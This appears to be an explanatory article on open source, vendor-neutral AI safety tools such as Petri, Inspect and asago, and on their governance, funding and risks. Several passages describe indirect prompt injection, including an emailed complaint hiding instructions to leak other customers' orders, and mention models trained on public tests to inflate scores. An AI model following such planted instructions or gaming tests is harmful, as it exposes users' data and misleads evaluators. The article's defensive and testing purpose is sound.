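# Open source, vendor-neutral tools for AI safety and the arguments over their governance

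## What shared AI safety tools are and what makes them vendor-neutral

Open source AI safety tools are programs for testing, restricting or documenting the behaviour of AI systems, under licences that let anyone read, use, change and redistribute the code. One example is Petri, which the AI company Anthropic launched in October 2025 to look for tendencies such as deception, flattery of the user and willingness to help with harmful requests. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a researcher writes a short description of a situation, and an "auditor" model plays it out with the model under test over many turns, using simulated tools. A "judge" model then scores the transcript against a fixed rubric. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body,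 made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation, so that the tool would stay independent of any AI lab and others would trust its results.

Companies, universities, governments and research institutes now build many such tools together, and often call the projects vendor-neutral, meaning that no single company can decide a project's direction, terms or name. Supporters say that sharing makes safety work cheaper, opens it to inspection and makes its builders accountable. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that holds the assets of many open source projects, calls itself "a neutral home where organizations that also compete can collaborate" in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). Critics ask who controls the shared projects,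 who pays for and maintains them, and what happens if a tool everyone relies on has a defect. Some of the suspicion is about money. Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, told a web standards mailing list about a new foundation for AI agent software. Another subscriber, Melvin Carvalho, replied that it looked like "a pay for access model" and pointed to a $350,000 membership that included a board seat.

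### The main kinds of tool

Evaluation frameworks test AI models, then record and score the results. Inspect, which AISI created, is a widely used example, and Petri now belongs to the same family of software. Red-teaming tools help people find a system's weaknesses by deliberately making it fail. Red Hat's *Introducing asago* describes one such tool, midojo, as a framework for testing AI agents against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides hostile instructions in material the agent will read. The two kinds of tool overlap, and Petri could go under either.

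Other tools work while a system is in use. A guardrail checks or blocks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions, for example by holding a payment an agent has ordered until a person approves it. Content-moderation software sorts what people or models post and sends doubtful items to a filter or a human reviewer. The non-profit ROOST maintains free software of this kind for online platforms.

The remaining kinds of tool deal with incident reports and written policies. Incident-sharing schemes collect reports of failures so that other organisations can avoid similar ones. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* proposes one such scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would gather reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, warn the parties affected and develop shared controls for recurring failures. Policy software links written rules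 to technical controls. For example, Red Hat and its partners are building asago to turn a company's AI rules into tests and then into guardrails.

### Open code, open weights, open governance

"Open" has at least three meanings in this field. Open source describes software and its licence. Open-weight describes an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Open governance concerns who makes the decisions. Laffan (2012) defines governance as control over a project beyond what its open source licence legally requires.

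A project can publish its code and still keep its governance closed. Laffan's research scored eight open source projects on 13 criteria, covering access to the code and to decisions, how the project accepts contributions, limits on derived products, and community structure. *Android only 23% open says report; Linux, Eclipse win praise* reproduces the 2011 results, in which the programming platform Eclipse scored 84% open, Linux 71% and Google's Android 23%. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the choice of criteria, and even the sympathetic reviewer who wrote that article could not tell how the researchers had reached 23%. But the scores vary widely, even though all eight projects had published their source code.

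A model can have open weights without open governance. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) compares several AI models with older software projects. It finds that Meta alone makes the decisions about its Llama models, with no public forum, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek decides its own releases. OLMo, a model from the non-profit research institute AI2, by contrast has a public roadmap.

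Anthropic's position shows that a company can favour open code and oppose open weights. It gave away Petri's code but stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that the chipmaker NVIDIA started in July 2026 to build open security tools. The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision at the time by citing concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons. Shared governance can also cover written specifications rather than code or models. The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched, produces specifications for assessing whether AI systems conform to requirements.

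Part of the confusion comes from advocates who use one argument for both software and model weights. The Linux Foundation credits the success of open source software to anyone being able to inspect it, then applies the same argument to weights. That step needs its own defence, because an engineer can read a guardrail's code and find the rule that let a request through, but can hardly read the billions of parameters in a downloaded model, even though they can run and probe it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, had a related problem. Its software definition requires the program to be available in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and when it asked what that form was for an AI system, nobody had a clear answer. It later published a separate definition, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*.

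### The layers of control

Control of a project involves several separate questions, as a 2025 dispute over NATS showed unusually clearly. NATS is a program that other programs use to exchange messages, and it has nothing to do with AI safety. The company Synadia gave NATS to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a part of the Linux Foundation, in 2018. In 2025 Synadia announced that it would withdraw the project and put the code under a licence that is not open source. Most of the detail here comes from *Protecting NATS and the integrity of open source* (2025), published by CNCF, which was a party to the dispute.

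The outermost layer is the licence. NATS uses Apache 2.0, whose permissions are irrevocable, so nobody can take back the versions already published. An owner can still relicense the tool, which means releasing later versions on different terms. Competitors that have built on it must then accept the new terms, stay on an ageing version or continue developing the old version themselves.

Contributors normally own the copyright in what they wrote, so relicensing a project normally needs the agreement of all of them, as curl's *Contributor License Agreement* notes. Many companies avoid this problem by asking contributors to sign a contributor licence agreement first. Under the most common ones, according to Linux Foundation's *Contributor License Agreements (CLAs)*, contributors keep their copyright and grant the project broader rights than the public licence gives everyone else. Some projects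 use such an agreement so that they can change the licence later. If the public licence obliges everyone to share their changes on the same terms, the company holding the agreements may be the only party able to sell a closed version of everybody's work. Under Apache 2.0 anyone may sell one, so the agreement matters less. A lighter alternative is the Developer Certificate of Origin, which gives no company extra rights. Producing OSS's *Contributor Agreements* explains it as a statement that the contributor has the right to submit the code and does so under the project's own licence.

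An open source licence lets anyone copy and change a project's code, but the trademark owner decides which products may carry its name. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Communities and Trademarks* (2020) treats neutral ownership of the trademark as a precondition for open governance. Its main example is Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Google, which created Kubernetes, insisted that the foundation own the name. The participating companies then spent months defining what a product must do to be called Kubernetes. Similarly, a company that owned the name of a safety test could decide who may report scores from a modified version under that name, and could refuse to let a stricter version use it.

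Synadia's main leverage in the NATS dispute was the trademark. CNCF says that the company had promised in writing to transfer its registrations and accepted $10,000 towards its legal costs, but never completed the transfer. The Stack's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* reports that in March 2025 Synadia's lawyers demanded the project's web domain and code repository within two weeks. CNCF refused and asked the US trademark office to cancel the registrations. The two sides settled on 1 May. According to CNCF (2025), Synadia agreed to assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation, CNCF kept the domain and the repositories, and any future closed version from Synadia will need a new name.

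Day to day, though, the most influential people are the maintainers, who can accept changes into the code. A company that employs most of them can leave a rival's correction unanswered for months or put its own customers' requests first. Written rules help. In *6 open governance questions every project needs to answer*, Chris Aniszczyk of CNCF recommends a public file on how decisions are made and how maintainers join and leave. The project rules of Linux Foundation Europe oblige participants to admit anyone who meets the requirements for contributing, "regardless of competitive interests", which is a usable test of vendor neutrality. But rules cannot provide independent maintainers. By CNCF's count, more than 700 organisations besides Synadia had contributed to NATS, yet maintainers with ties to Synadia appear to have held a private vote to leave the foundation, and CNCF had to appeal in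 public for new maintainers.

A technical steering committee often sits above the maintainers and decides what goes into the software when they cannot agree. Under GitHub's *Minimum Viable Governance*, a ready-made set of rules for projects of any size, maintainers work by consensus and refer what they cannot settle to the committee, which can take a majority vote. A company with most of the committee's seats can therefore decide any dispute that reaches it.

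The governing board decides budget and strategy, and membership dues often buy seats on it. The Agentic AI Foundation, the body that prompted Carvalho's remark, limits its top tier to eight members, who each pay $350,000 and get a guaranteed seat. Members at the $200,000 level can nominate candidates for a shared elected seat. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free but have no vote. The board also appointed a technical committee with one representative from each of the eight top-tier members, as its chair, Amazon's David Nalley, explains in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026). Anyone may watch the committee's meetings, and members of every level may join the working groups. This structure is vendor-neutral because none of the eight can decide alone, but it leaves the main decisions to organisations that can afford the dues.

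Control of the budget is less visible than control of the code. Whoever controls the budget decides which projects get a security audit, legal help or paid staff, and a company that supplies most of the money can get its way by threatening to withdraw it. Even modest sums can matter. For example, CNCF paid a little over $90,000 for two outside audits of NATS.

People who worry about control are usually told that anyone can fork an open source project, that is, copy the code and develop it independently. The software company Grafana forked CNCF's Cortex project and named its version Mimir, while others carried on with Cortex. The right to fork protects users against losing the code, but it doesn't give them the project's name, web address, maintainers or budget. If a fork of a safety tool changes how a test works, its scores may also no longer be comparable with the original's, and comparison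 is much of the reason for sharing a test. A scheme like SAFE would draw its value from confidential reports, and copying its software would not provide them.

### Hosts, funding and accountability

These assets need a host, and the simplest is a company. It pays for the tool out of its own revenue, as Anthropic did with Petri, but can drop it when priorities change. Outsiders may also distrust the arrangement. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that one company largely directed an industry security coalition. NVIDIA transferred the alliance to the Linux Foundation about five weeks after launching it.

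Foundations are funded mainly by membership dues and sponsorship. In the usual Linux Foundation arrangement, which the Continuous Delivery Foundation describes for its own projects, the foundation owns the names and logos and the authors keep their copyright. Meta moved PyTorch, its machine-learning library, to a foundation in 2022. The Agentic AI Foundation grew from three projects in December 2025 to ten by October 2026, the latest donated by OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). The AI Alliance, a membership body for open AI development, consists of a US charity for research, software and education and a linked US trade association that may lobby and set commercial standards for its industry.

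An independent non-profit such as Meridian Labs has no dues-paying members to satisfy, but it needs grants or contracts. In AI safety, much of the grant money comes from a few philanthropic funders, and some of their wealth depends on the AI industry. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a safety research non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant, and that the next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings. A non-profit can therefore be governed independently of every AI lab while its income still rises and falls with how well the labs do financially.

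Government bodies use public money to build tools themselves or to pay others to maintain them. AISI does both. Manifund's *Inspect Evals* reports that the team behind Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, expected £53,000 from an AISI contract for one three-month period. The team's real budget had fallen because the contract's value now had to include 20% value added tax. Hosts also work together. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* quotes Petri's documentation, which presents the tool as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and AISI's red team, building on Anthropic's work.

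Supporters expect shared hosting to make safety work accountable. "Accountable" can mean little more than "public", but in a stricter sense it means that people outside a project can see what was done, learn why, and obtain a remedy. Open code and recorded meetings help outsiders see what was done, but the reasons are harder to learn. *Toward Community-Governed Safety* points out that OpenAI has released moderation tools whose reasoning users can inspect, but not the policies and examples that guide its own safety systems. According to Red Hat's *From policy to production*, Red Hat and its partners plan for asago, a project still in formation, to produce an audit trail that lets a reviewer trace each control back to the policy clause behind it.

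Remedies are rarest. If a member's project breaks the AI Alliance's requirements on matters such as licensing and transparency, the alliance's rules allow it to call on its wider membership and contributors to fix the problem. That could help a developer whom the member has shut out, but it provides no specific remedy for someone harmed when a shared guardrail fails. The right to fork is also of little use to someone who never ran the software.

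## The arguments for and against in theory

Supporters of shared, vendor-neutral safety tools argue mainly that sharing cuts costs, protects users from a vendor that changes its terms, lets outsiders inspect the tools, and makes results comparable. Critics' main objections are that paying members may capture a project, other firms may use the tool without paying, nobody may be responsible when it fails, one defect may affect every user at once, and developers can train their models to pass public tests. Several of these objections start from the same facts as the arguments in favour, so it helps to consider them together.

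*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed recent version of the supporters' case. It is the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco in November 2024. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hosted and funded the meeting with Columbia University. The hosts had a stake in the conclusions. According to Mozilla's *ROOST*, Mozilla also gave a seed grant to the Columbia research that became the content-moderation non-profit ROOST. But the proceedings also list many faults in existing open tools, and those admissions are harder to attribute to advocacy.

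### Shared costs and free riding

The cost argument is that firms should build a single tool together if several of them need it, building it costs more than any one of them would gain, and an extra user adds almost nothing to the cost. The argument also requires that the firms don't compete with one another on the tool.

In a hypothetical case, a tool costs 5 million to build and saves each of ten firms 1.2 million. A firm that built it alone would lose 3.8 million, so none would build it alone. If the ten split the cost equally, each pays 0.5 million and ends up 0.7 million better off, a joint gain of 7 million.

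The premise that firms duplicate work has some support. François and colleagues say that developers report duplicated tools that often don't work together, and that these problems add to development time and cost. Developers who use open-weight models are affected most, because most closed models have some built-in safety filters. In *ROOST*, written for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Jernite adds that small developers often can't afford to build safety tools from scratch and sometimes can't get access to existing ones. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that the companies that train the most capable models could also avoid redundant work by sharing evaluation metrics and safety techniques, and that pooled computing power would help smaller labs with testing.

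It is less clear that companies don't compete on safety tools. Jernite complains that they often guard these tools as a competitive advantage. Lerner and Tirole (2002) argue in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* that a company will give code away only if it expects to gain more profit on something else it sells than it gives up on the code. A cloud provider might give away a guardrail, for example, because customers will rent its computers to run it. Lerner and Tirole add that the temptation to give code away is strongest for a company that is too small to compete with the code or has fallen behind. If that holds for safety tools, some donated tools will be ones that weren't selling.

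The free-riding objection follows from the same numbers. An open source licence lets a firm use the tool whether or not it paid. If one firm drops out and the other nine still build the tool, each of the nine pays about 0.56 million, while the firm that dropped out gains the full 1.2 million instead of 0.7 million. If only half the firms paid, those five would still come out ahead, since each would spend 1 million to save 1.2 million. Four would lose money, since each would have to spend 1.25 million. But every firm would rather let the others pay, so they may all wait for one another.

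People have more reason to leave the work to others when there are many potential contributors, because a single contribution then rarely decides whether the tool gets built. Lerner and Tirole describe a model by the economist Johnson in which each programmer knows only their own costs and benefits. In this model, the chance that somebody writes the program need not rise with the number of people who could write it. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) reviews research that finds most companies don't give back enough to sustain the open source projects they use.

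The best reply is that free riding is a reason to organise shared funding. Lerner and Tirole expect company subsidies to stay small unless the beneficiaries form a consortium, such as a foundation with membership dues. A foundation can offer paying members benefits that the licence doesn't give everyone, such as a board seat or the right to use a certification mark. An incident-sharing scheme can discourage free riding more easily than a code project, because it can withhold its reports from firms that don't contribute.

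Governments could also pay for safety tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes public funding for tests of the most advanced models, treated like national measurement standards and scaled to the pace of model improvement. The pace matters because the 5 million in the example is a single payment, while a safety test needs new material as models change. Firms that agreed to share the building costs can still leave the upkeep to others. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, also recommends public money for maintaining open source software and for open safety benchmarks.

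Another reply comes from research on commons, resources that a community shares. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for a long time. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists features that these arrangements had in common, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, contributions in proportion to benefits, monitoring, and rules that most of the people affected could help change.

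These principles have to be adapted for software, because copying a program, unlike catching a fish, leaves no less for anyone else. Users can still exhaust the maintainers' time, since every bug report and request for help draws on it. For a safety tool, clear boundaries could mean stating who is entitled to the maintainers' help, and proportionate costs could mean that the heaviest users supply the most money or staff. Neither requires a change to the licence. But if a user cheats, an open source project can only withhold its help, whereas a fishing village can shut a cheating member out.

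### Changes of terms and capture

A firm that builds its systems around a tool can't easily leave it. If one vendor owns the tool, that vendor can later raise the price, put new versions under a stricter licence or end support. Economists call this danger "hold-up". No member of a neutral body can take these steps alone, so on this argument a firm takes a smaller risk by adopting the neutral tool.

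The firm should adopt the tool if *s* is greater than *pL*, where *s* is what it saves by adopting, *p* is the chance that the terms change, and *L* is the loss if they do. With invented figures of 1.2 million for *s* and 4 million for *L*, *p* must be below 0.3. At a 10% chance of a change, the expected loss is 0.4 million and adoption is clearly worthwhile. At 50%, it is 2 million and the firm should not adopt the tool, even though it works well. The rule assumes that the firm judges risks by their average cost. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 4 million should want a much lower *p*.

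An open source licence mainly lowers *L*, because the firm can keep the old version and pay someone to maintain it. If that halves the loss to 2 million, the firm can accept any *p* below 0.6. Neutral control lowers *p*, because several companies must agree to a change, and those that use the tool themselves would bear some of the loss. A foundation that owns the name can also stop a departing company from taking the name with it.

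A guardrail may rely on a vendor's model to judge each request, and an update to that model can change what gets through even if the guardrail's own code stays the same. François and colleagues argue that developers who control their safety tools at every layer are less exposed to unexpected model updates. However, this benefit comes from being able to run the tool yourself, and a firm can have it even when one company makes all the decisions about the code.

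A vendor may also want to lower *p*, since customers who fear a change won't adopt its tool, but it is hard to make the promise believable. When Netscape released part of its web browser's code in 1998 under the name Mozilla, it first insisted on the right to turn outside contributions into a proprietary product. Lerner and Tirole report that developers objected and that the final licence removed that right. Outsiders contributed little in the first year, but the economists attribute much of this to code so tightly interwoven that newcomers couldn't work on one part at a time. They also draw on a model by Dessein, in which an owner with formal control gains by handing it to an intermediary whose interests lie between the owner's and those of the people doing the work. The owner loses some control but gets more effort from people who now trust the arrangement.

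Foundations can be intermediaries of this kind. In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) used interviews and observation to study four open source communities that worked with companies defending proprietary software. The two sides had opposed interests but cooperated by creating a separate body between them to handle governance, membership, ownership and control over production. Keeping those four matters apart lets a company join without owning the project, or pay for it without deciding what goes into the code. But in the cases they studied, a community of programmers already existed. Where companies set up an AI safety coalition themselves, there may be no comparable community to bargain with them.

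Even good neutral control leaves *p* above zero. Members can vote together for a change that benefits them and hurts outsiders, or amend the charter meant to prevent this. They can also stop paying, and for a firm that depends on updates, an abandoned tool is much like a withdrawn one. Lerner and Tirole describe another route, which they call hijacking, in which a participant builds a valuable module with a proprietary interface and other developers start to write for it. In AI safety, a company could add a paid scoring service to a free evaluation framework, and most new tests might come to depend on it. Users would then face new terms even though the framework's licence and owner had not changed.

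A more general worry is capture. A foundation needs money, the companies that pay get seats, and the tools test or restrict those companies' own products. Critics conclude that the foundation's decisions will come to favour those companies, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose a board can afford either a faster interface or a test for a weakness that all its members' models share. The members may choose the interface for ordinary commercial reasons, leaving the weakness untested. Mozilla welcomes ROOST's mix of technology companies and philanthropies because it gives many parties a stake in the project's success. *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (Khan, 2025) lists Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox among the companies. A critic can see their involvement as a conflict of interest.

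Companies have sometimes said what they hope to gain from open source. Osborne quotes a leaked memo from inside Google advising the company to "own the ecosystem and let open source work for us". *If open source is to win, it must go public* warns that work people contribute to a commons can end up under private ownership, as "a subsidized club good that looks like a public good". Osborne also notes that foundations don't always prevent one group from dominating. In OpenStack, a family of cloud software projects, about 10% of the companies made 80% of the code changes.

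That figure is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because most open source work is this concentrated, whether or not companies are involved. Lerner and Tirole cite an analysis of 25 million lines of open source code in which the top tenth of contributors wrote 72%. They also cite a study of the Apache web server, where 15 developers made between 83% and 91% of the changes. Counts of code changes also can't show capture, which means that decisions went the funders' way when they otherwise would not have.

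The best reply to the capture objection is that when one vendor owns a tool, it already makes every decision. A board of rivals is an improvement because each has a reason to block rules that favour another. That check fails when the members' interests align, for example if they all prefer an easier test. A project can protect itself further by separating votes from money. The Apache Software Foundation admits individuals as members for their work on its projects, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* calls for publicly funded test bodies that are legally insulated from the companies they evaluate. Commons research supports giving votes to most of the people affected, which would include users who pay no dues. However, companies may pay less for a seat without a vote, and free riding would then become the larger problem.

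### Inspection and responsibility

Faults in an open tool should be found sooner because outsiders can read and run it. Some of them know things that its builders don't, or have reasons to look for faults that the builders would rather not find, and they can report or repair what they discover. Khan credits this "many eyes" principle with faster detection of vulnerabilities in computer security since the 1980s. Lerner and Tirole point out that users who test a commercial program before its release can usually only report a fault, while users of open source software can also fix it.

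Closed services can prevent researchers from running even simple checks. A content filter normally gives each message a score and blocks those above a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, and researchers need the scores to measure that trade-off. François and colleagues note that some commercial services don't release these scores, which makes standard accuracy measures impossible to calculate.

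One objection to open source safety tools is that attackers can read the code too. François and colleagues respond by citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which judges that most security specialists think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of such tools anyway. The comparison with security tools works better for some AI safety tools than for others. An attacker gains little from an evaluation framework but more from a guardrail, because someone with a copy can try thousands of wordings in private until one gets through.

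The argument also assumes that somebody will inspect the tools. Lerner and Tirole explain much volunteer programming by the reputation and job offers it can bring. These incentives favour visible and interesting problems. In the 25 million lines of code they discuss, more than three-quarters of nearly 13,000 contributors had made only one contribution. Checking whether a scoring rule measures the harm it is meant to measure is slow work that few people will notice. François and colleagues cite World Privacy Forum research which found that many tools in the OECD's public catalogue for trustworthy AI used faulty or discredited methods to assess qualities such as fairness. Outsiders found the problem only after the OECD had listed the tools. Funding reviewers could make up for the lack of volunteers.

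Openness also makes it harder to say who is accountable for a failure. Suppose a shared filter misses messages about self-harm in Portuguese. The programmer who wrote the filter gave it away without a warranty, the foundation only hosts the code, and the company using it assumed that others had tested it. A user who comes to harm has no obvious party to claim against. Lerner and Tirole observe that the lack of liability makes users more worried about quality than they are with commercial software. Khan notes that a widely used open source component can depend on a few developers who carry disproportionate responsibility for it. François and colleagues call accountability and redress a critical part of the discussion, but leave them outside the scope of their paper.

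The strongest reply is that the company that deploys the tool should answer for it. François and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the safety of an AI system without considering its intended use. The deploying company knows that use, including details such as whether its customers write in Portuguese. It can also buy support from a firm that accepts contractual obligations, much as Red Hat sells support for Linux. A commercial vendor isn't always easier to hold accountable, since software contracts usually cap the vendor's liability.

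This reply works for a bank with its own engineers, but a charity or small platform that adopts the filter because it can't afford to build one probably can't afford to test it either. The reply also gives nobody a duty to repair the shared code, so ten companies using the filter could each patch their own copy and leave the original broken. A foundation can reduce the problem by naming people who must respond to reported faults by a deadline, but it then has to pay for their time.

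### Comparable scores and public tests

A model's safety score depends on the questions, the instructions that go with them and how the answers are marked. When each developer chooses its own, a difference between two scores may come from the models or from the tests. A shared tool holds the test constant, so differences between scores should reflect the models more closely, and customers and regulators can compare the models.

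François and colleagues found many overlapping tests of harmful content and no standard among them. Even the categories of harm differ, so anyone combining two datasets may have to relabel the examples. OpenAI and Anthropic partly worked around this problem in 2025, when each ran its own internal evaluations on the other's public models, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* describes. Such an exchange lets each company compare two models on one test, but it requires a new agreement every time, and a third developer has no way to join.

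A common tool doesn't guarantee comparable results, because two teams can run the same test with different settings or give the model different tools. If the marking method is poor, comparable results can also be wrong in the same way. And a good overall score may reveal little about how well a model performs in a particular use. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), a workshop report, calls for tests that fit particular fields and tasks and that cover accountability and social effects as well as technical performance. Such specialised tests make results more relevant to one group of users but harder to compare across all of them.

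Another difficulty is that developers can train on a published test. They may do so deliberately, or by accident if their training data from the web includes the questions. Either way, a model can learn the expected answers without becoming safer in situations that the test doesn't cover. The incentive to train on a test grows with the number of people who rely on its score, so a successful shared test is the most exposed. François and colleagues report that most existing evaluations of harmful content are fixed sets of single questions, which are the easiest kind to learn, and call for tests that change.

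To make it harder to train models on its tests, a project can publish the software and marking rules but keep some questions private and replace them regularly. It can also generate new situations for each run, as Petri's auditor model does. Training on a test matters less when the test covers a behaviour so broadly that a model can pass only by learning that behaviour, though it is hard to know when a test is that broad.

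Private questions weaken the case for openness because outsiders can't inspect them and whoever keeps them gains power over the results. If a member company keeps them, its rivals will suspect it of training on them. A public institute or an independent non-profit is easier to trust with them. Replacing questions costs money every year, and specialists in subjects such as medicine or biology are expensive. *The Benchmark Ceiling* proposes that public institutes recruit and pay these specialists, and suggests that market wages may be lower than the social value of the work.

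### Common faults

A defect in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. The usual example is Log4j, a small open source component that records what programs do. In 2021 engineers found a flaw in it that let attackers take over the computers running it, and a very large number of commercial products turned out to include Log4j. Khan concludes from this that neglected shared components can spread vulnerabilities widely.

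One argument for having more than one tool is that a second tool can catch faults the first misses. Suppose two tools each miss 10% of faults, independently of each other. A firm that runs both would miss 10% of 10%, or 1%, while a firm that relies on one shared tool would miss 10%.

The joint miss rate depends on the share of the first tool's misses that the second tool also misses. If the tools fail independently, that share is 10% and the joint rate is 1%. If the second tool misses half of what the first missed, the joint rate is 5%. If it misses all of what the first missed, the joint rate is 10% and the second tool adds nothing.

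There are good reasons to expect overlap in AI safety. Some faults are hard for any tool to catch. Different teams use the same public lists of attacks and categories of harm, and François and colleagues found that existing filters focus mainly on text, chatbots and English. Two such filters could easily miss the same Portuguese message. The proceedings contain a more direct example, although they don't present it as one. They list Llama Guard, a model from Meta that labels messages as safe or unsafe, among the available filters. They also list an early safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons that used classifiers based on Llama Guard to mark the answers. If a developer used both, a harmful answer that Llama Guard failed to recognise could pass the filter and then count as safe in the test.

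Whether one well-funded tool beats two weak ones also depends on how much the weak tools' misses overlap. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a good tool misses 10% of faults and two cheaper ones miss 30% each. If the cheaper tools' misses are independent, both tools miss the same 9% of faults, so the pair is slightly better than the good tool. But if the second misses more than a third of what the first missed, the good tool is better. That share would be 30% under independence, so a little extra overlap is enough to change the result. Running two guardrails also adds false alarms. If each independently blocks 5% of harmless requests, and either can block a request, the pair blocks almost 10%.

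The comparison changes again when several firms are involved. Suppose ten firms face the same fault, and each tool has a 10% chance of missing it. If all ten share one tool, there is a 10% chance that the fault gets past all of them and a 90% chance that it gets past none. If they use ten independent tools, it will almost never get past all ten, but there is a 65% chance that it gets past at least one. On average, one firm is affected in either case. The shared tool is better when a single failure is enough to cause most of the harm, such as a leak of instructions for a weapon. Separate tools are better when the main danger is simultaneous failure, such as ten banks' payment agents going wrong on the same morning.

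Cost limits how many different tools the firms can fund. Ten separate tools at 5 million each would cost 50 million, while the savings in the earlier example were 12 million. Two shared tools would cost 10 million, which still leaves a joint gain of 2 million. The second tool is worth buying if the extra faults it catches would have cost the firms more than 5 million.

Supporters reply that one repair to a shared tool can protect all its users, and Khan argues that a diverse group of contributors can often respond faster. This holds for known faults, provided users install the repair. A better answer to undiscovered faults is to share the parts where variety adds little, such as the interface and record-keeping, and let users plug in detectors from different teams. The shared parts still need careful testing, since a defect there would affect every detector.

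### Which claims are empirical

The calculations are correct given their assumptions, so the disagreement is about the input figures and how people behave. Researchers can find out whether people harmed by a shared tool get compensation, but who ought to pay it is a question of values. Most of the other claims can be tested, as the table sets out.

Comparisons of projects before and after a change in governance need care, because companies choose which projects to donate, and a project that grows afterwards may have been growing already. A project may also become safer to depend on without growing. Osborne mentions a study of PyTorch that found no net rise in activity after Meta gave up control, but that result doesn't show whether the risk of a harmful change fell.

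| Argument | What has to be true | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost | Firms would otherwise build overlapping tools | Spending and staff time before and after firms adopt a shared tool |
| Change of terms | Harmful changes are rarer under neutral control | Licence changes in company-owned and foundation-owned projects, and their cost to users |
| Inspection | Outsiders look, and find faults that the builders missed | Who reported each fault, how old it was and how quickly maintainers fixed it |
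| Comparable results | Separate teams get similar scores for the same model | Repeated runs of one test by different teams |
| Capture | Payers obtain decisions that others would have made differently | Votes, budgets and rejected proposals, especially where a payer's product stood to look bad |
| Free riding | Too few users pay for upkeep | Contributions compared with use, unanswered fault reports and maintainers' hours |
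| Diffuse responsibility | Failures go unrepaired or uncompensated more often than with a vendor's product | Incident histories, contracts and legal claims |
| Common faults | Different tools miss different faults | Several tools run on the same known faults, with a count of shared misses |
| Training on public tests | Scores rise without safer behaviour | Scores on public questions compared with new, private ones of equal difficulty |

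## Founding documents of two coalitions formed in 2026

Most of those tests need several years of records, and two coalitions that formed in the summer of 2026 are too young to have them. But their founding documents give an early view of who will control the code, the money and the findings. One, asago, is building software that turns a company's written AI policy into tests and controls. The other, the Open Secure AI Alliance, is much larger. It wants open defences for AI agents and has proposed SAFE, an incident exchange. Red Hat and NVIDIA belong to both coalitions.

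### From a policy clause to a running control

Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, announced asago (AI Safety and Governance Orchestration) on 4 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat leads open-source project to automate AI governance* (2026). Red Hat lists IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Brave Software and Alquimia AI as partners. The other partners come from research: the Alan Turing Institute in London, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, North Carolina State University, Interdisciplinary Transformation University Austria and the EvalEval coalition.

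Stuart Battersby, who speaks for the project, joined Red Hat when it bought his company, Chatterbox Labs, in December 2025. In IT Brew's *Red Hat launches ‘asago’ open-source community*, he complained of "slow processes" for turning AI policies into working software. As Red Hat describes the current process, one team writes the policy and someone else reads it to find the risks it mentions. Someone then decides which risks apply to a particular agent and which of those a test could detect. Engineers build the tests, run them, fix problems and test again. An auditor may later struggle to reconstruct what people did and why. Red Hat wants asago to connect existing testing tools and guardrails into one process, and to fill gaps where no tool exists.

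Suppose a furniture shop wants to deploy a customer service agent that can look up orders, and the shop's policy includes the clause "the agent must not reveal customer records". A component that Red Hat calls the policy mapper would read the policy and match each clause to an entry in IBM's AI Risk Atlas, a catalogue of ways AI systems can go wrong. The right entry for this clause would be about an agent disclosing information to someone who isn't entitled to it. The mapper would put the entry on a "risk card" with every other risk the policy touches on, including those no automatic test can address. Red Hat also plans to use the atlas to link each risk to outside rules such as the EU AI Act and the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

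Next, a scenario generator would analyze the shop's agent for ways it might break the clause. A caller might give a stranger's order number and ask where the sofa is going. An emailed complaint might contain hidden instructions to attach other people's orders, the kind of attack midojo tests. The software would then generate fictional customers and orders, and run the scenarios in existing testing frameworks through a platform called EvalHub.

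If the agent reads out a stranger's address in 12 of 200 attempts, a recommender would propose a repair, and the shop would apply it and rerun the tests. Red Hat expects the early recommendations to be guardrails, such as a filter that removes addresses from replies. A safer repair here would be to let the agent open only the logged-in customer's record, so that it has no access to anyone else's address. Red Hat foresees recommendations for other parts of the system later.

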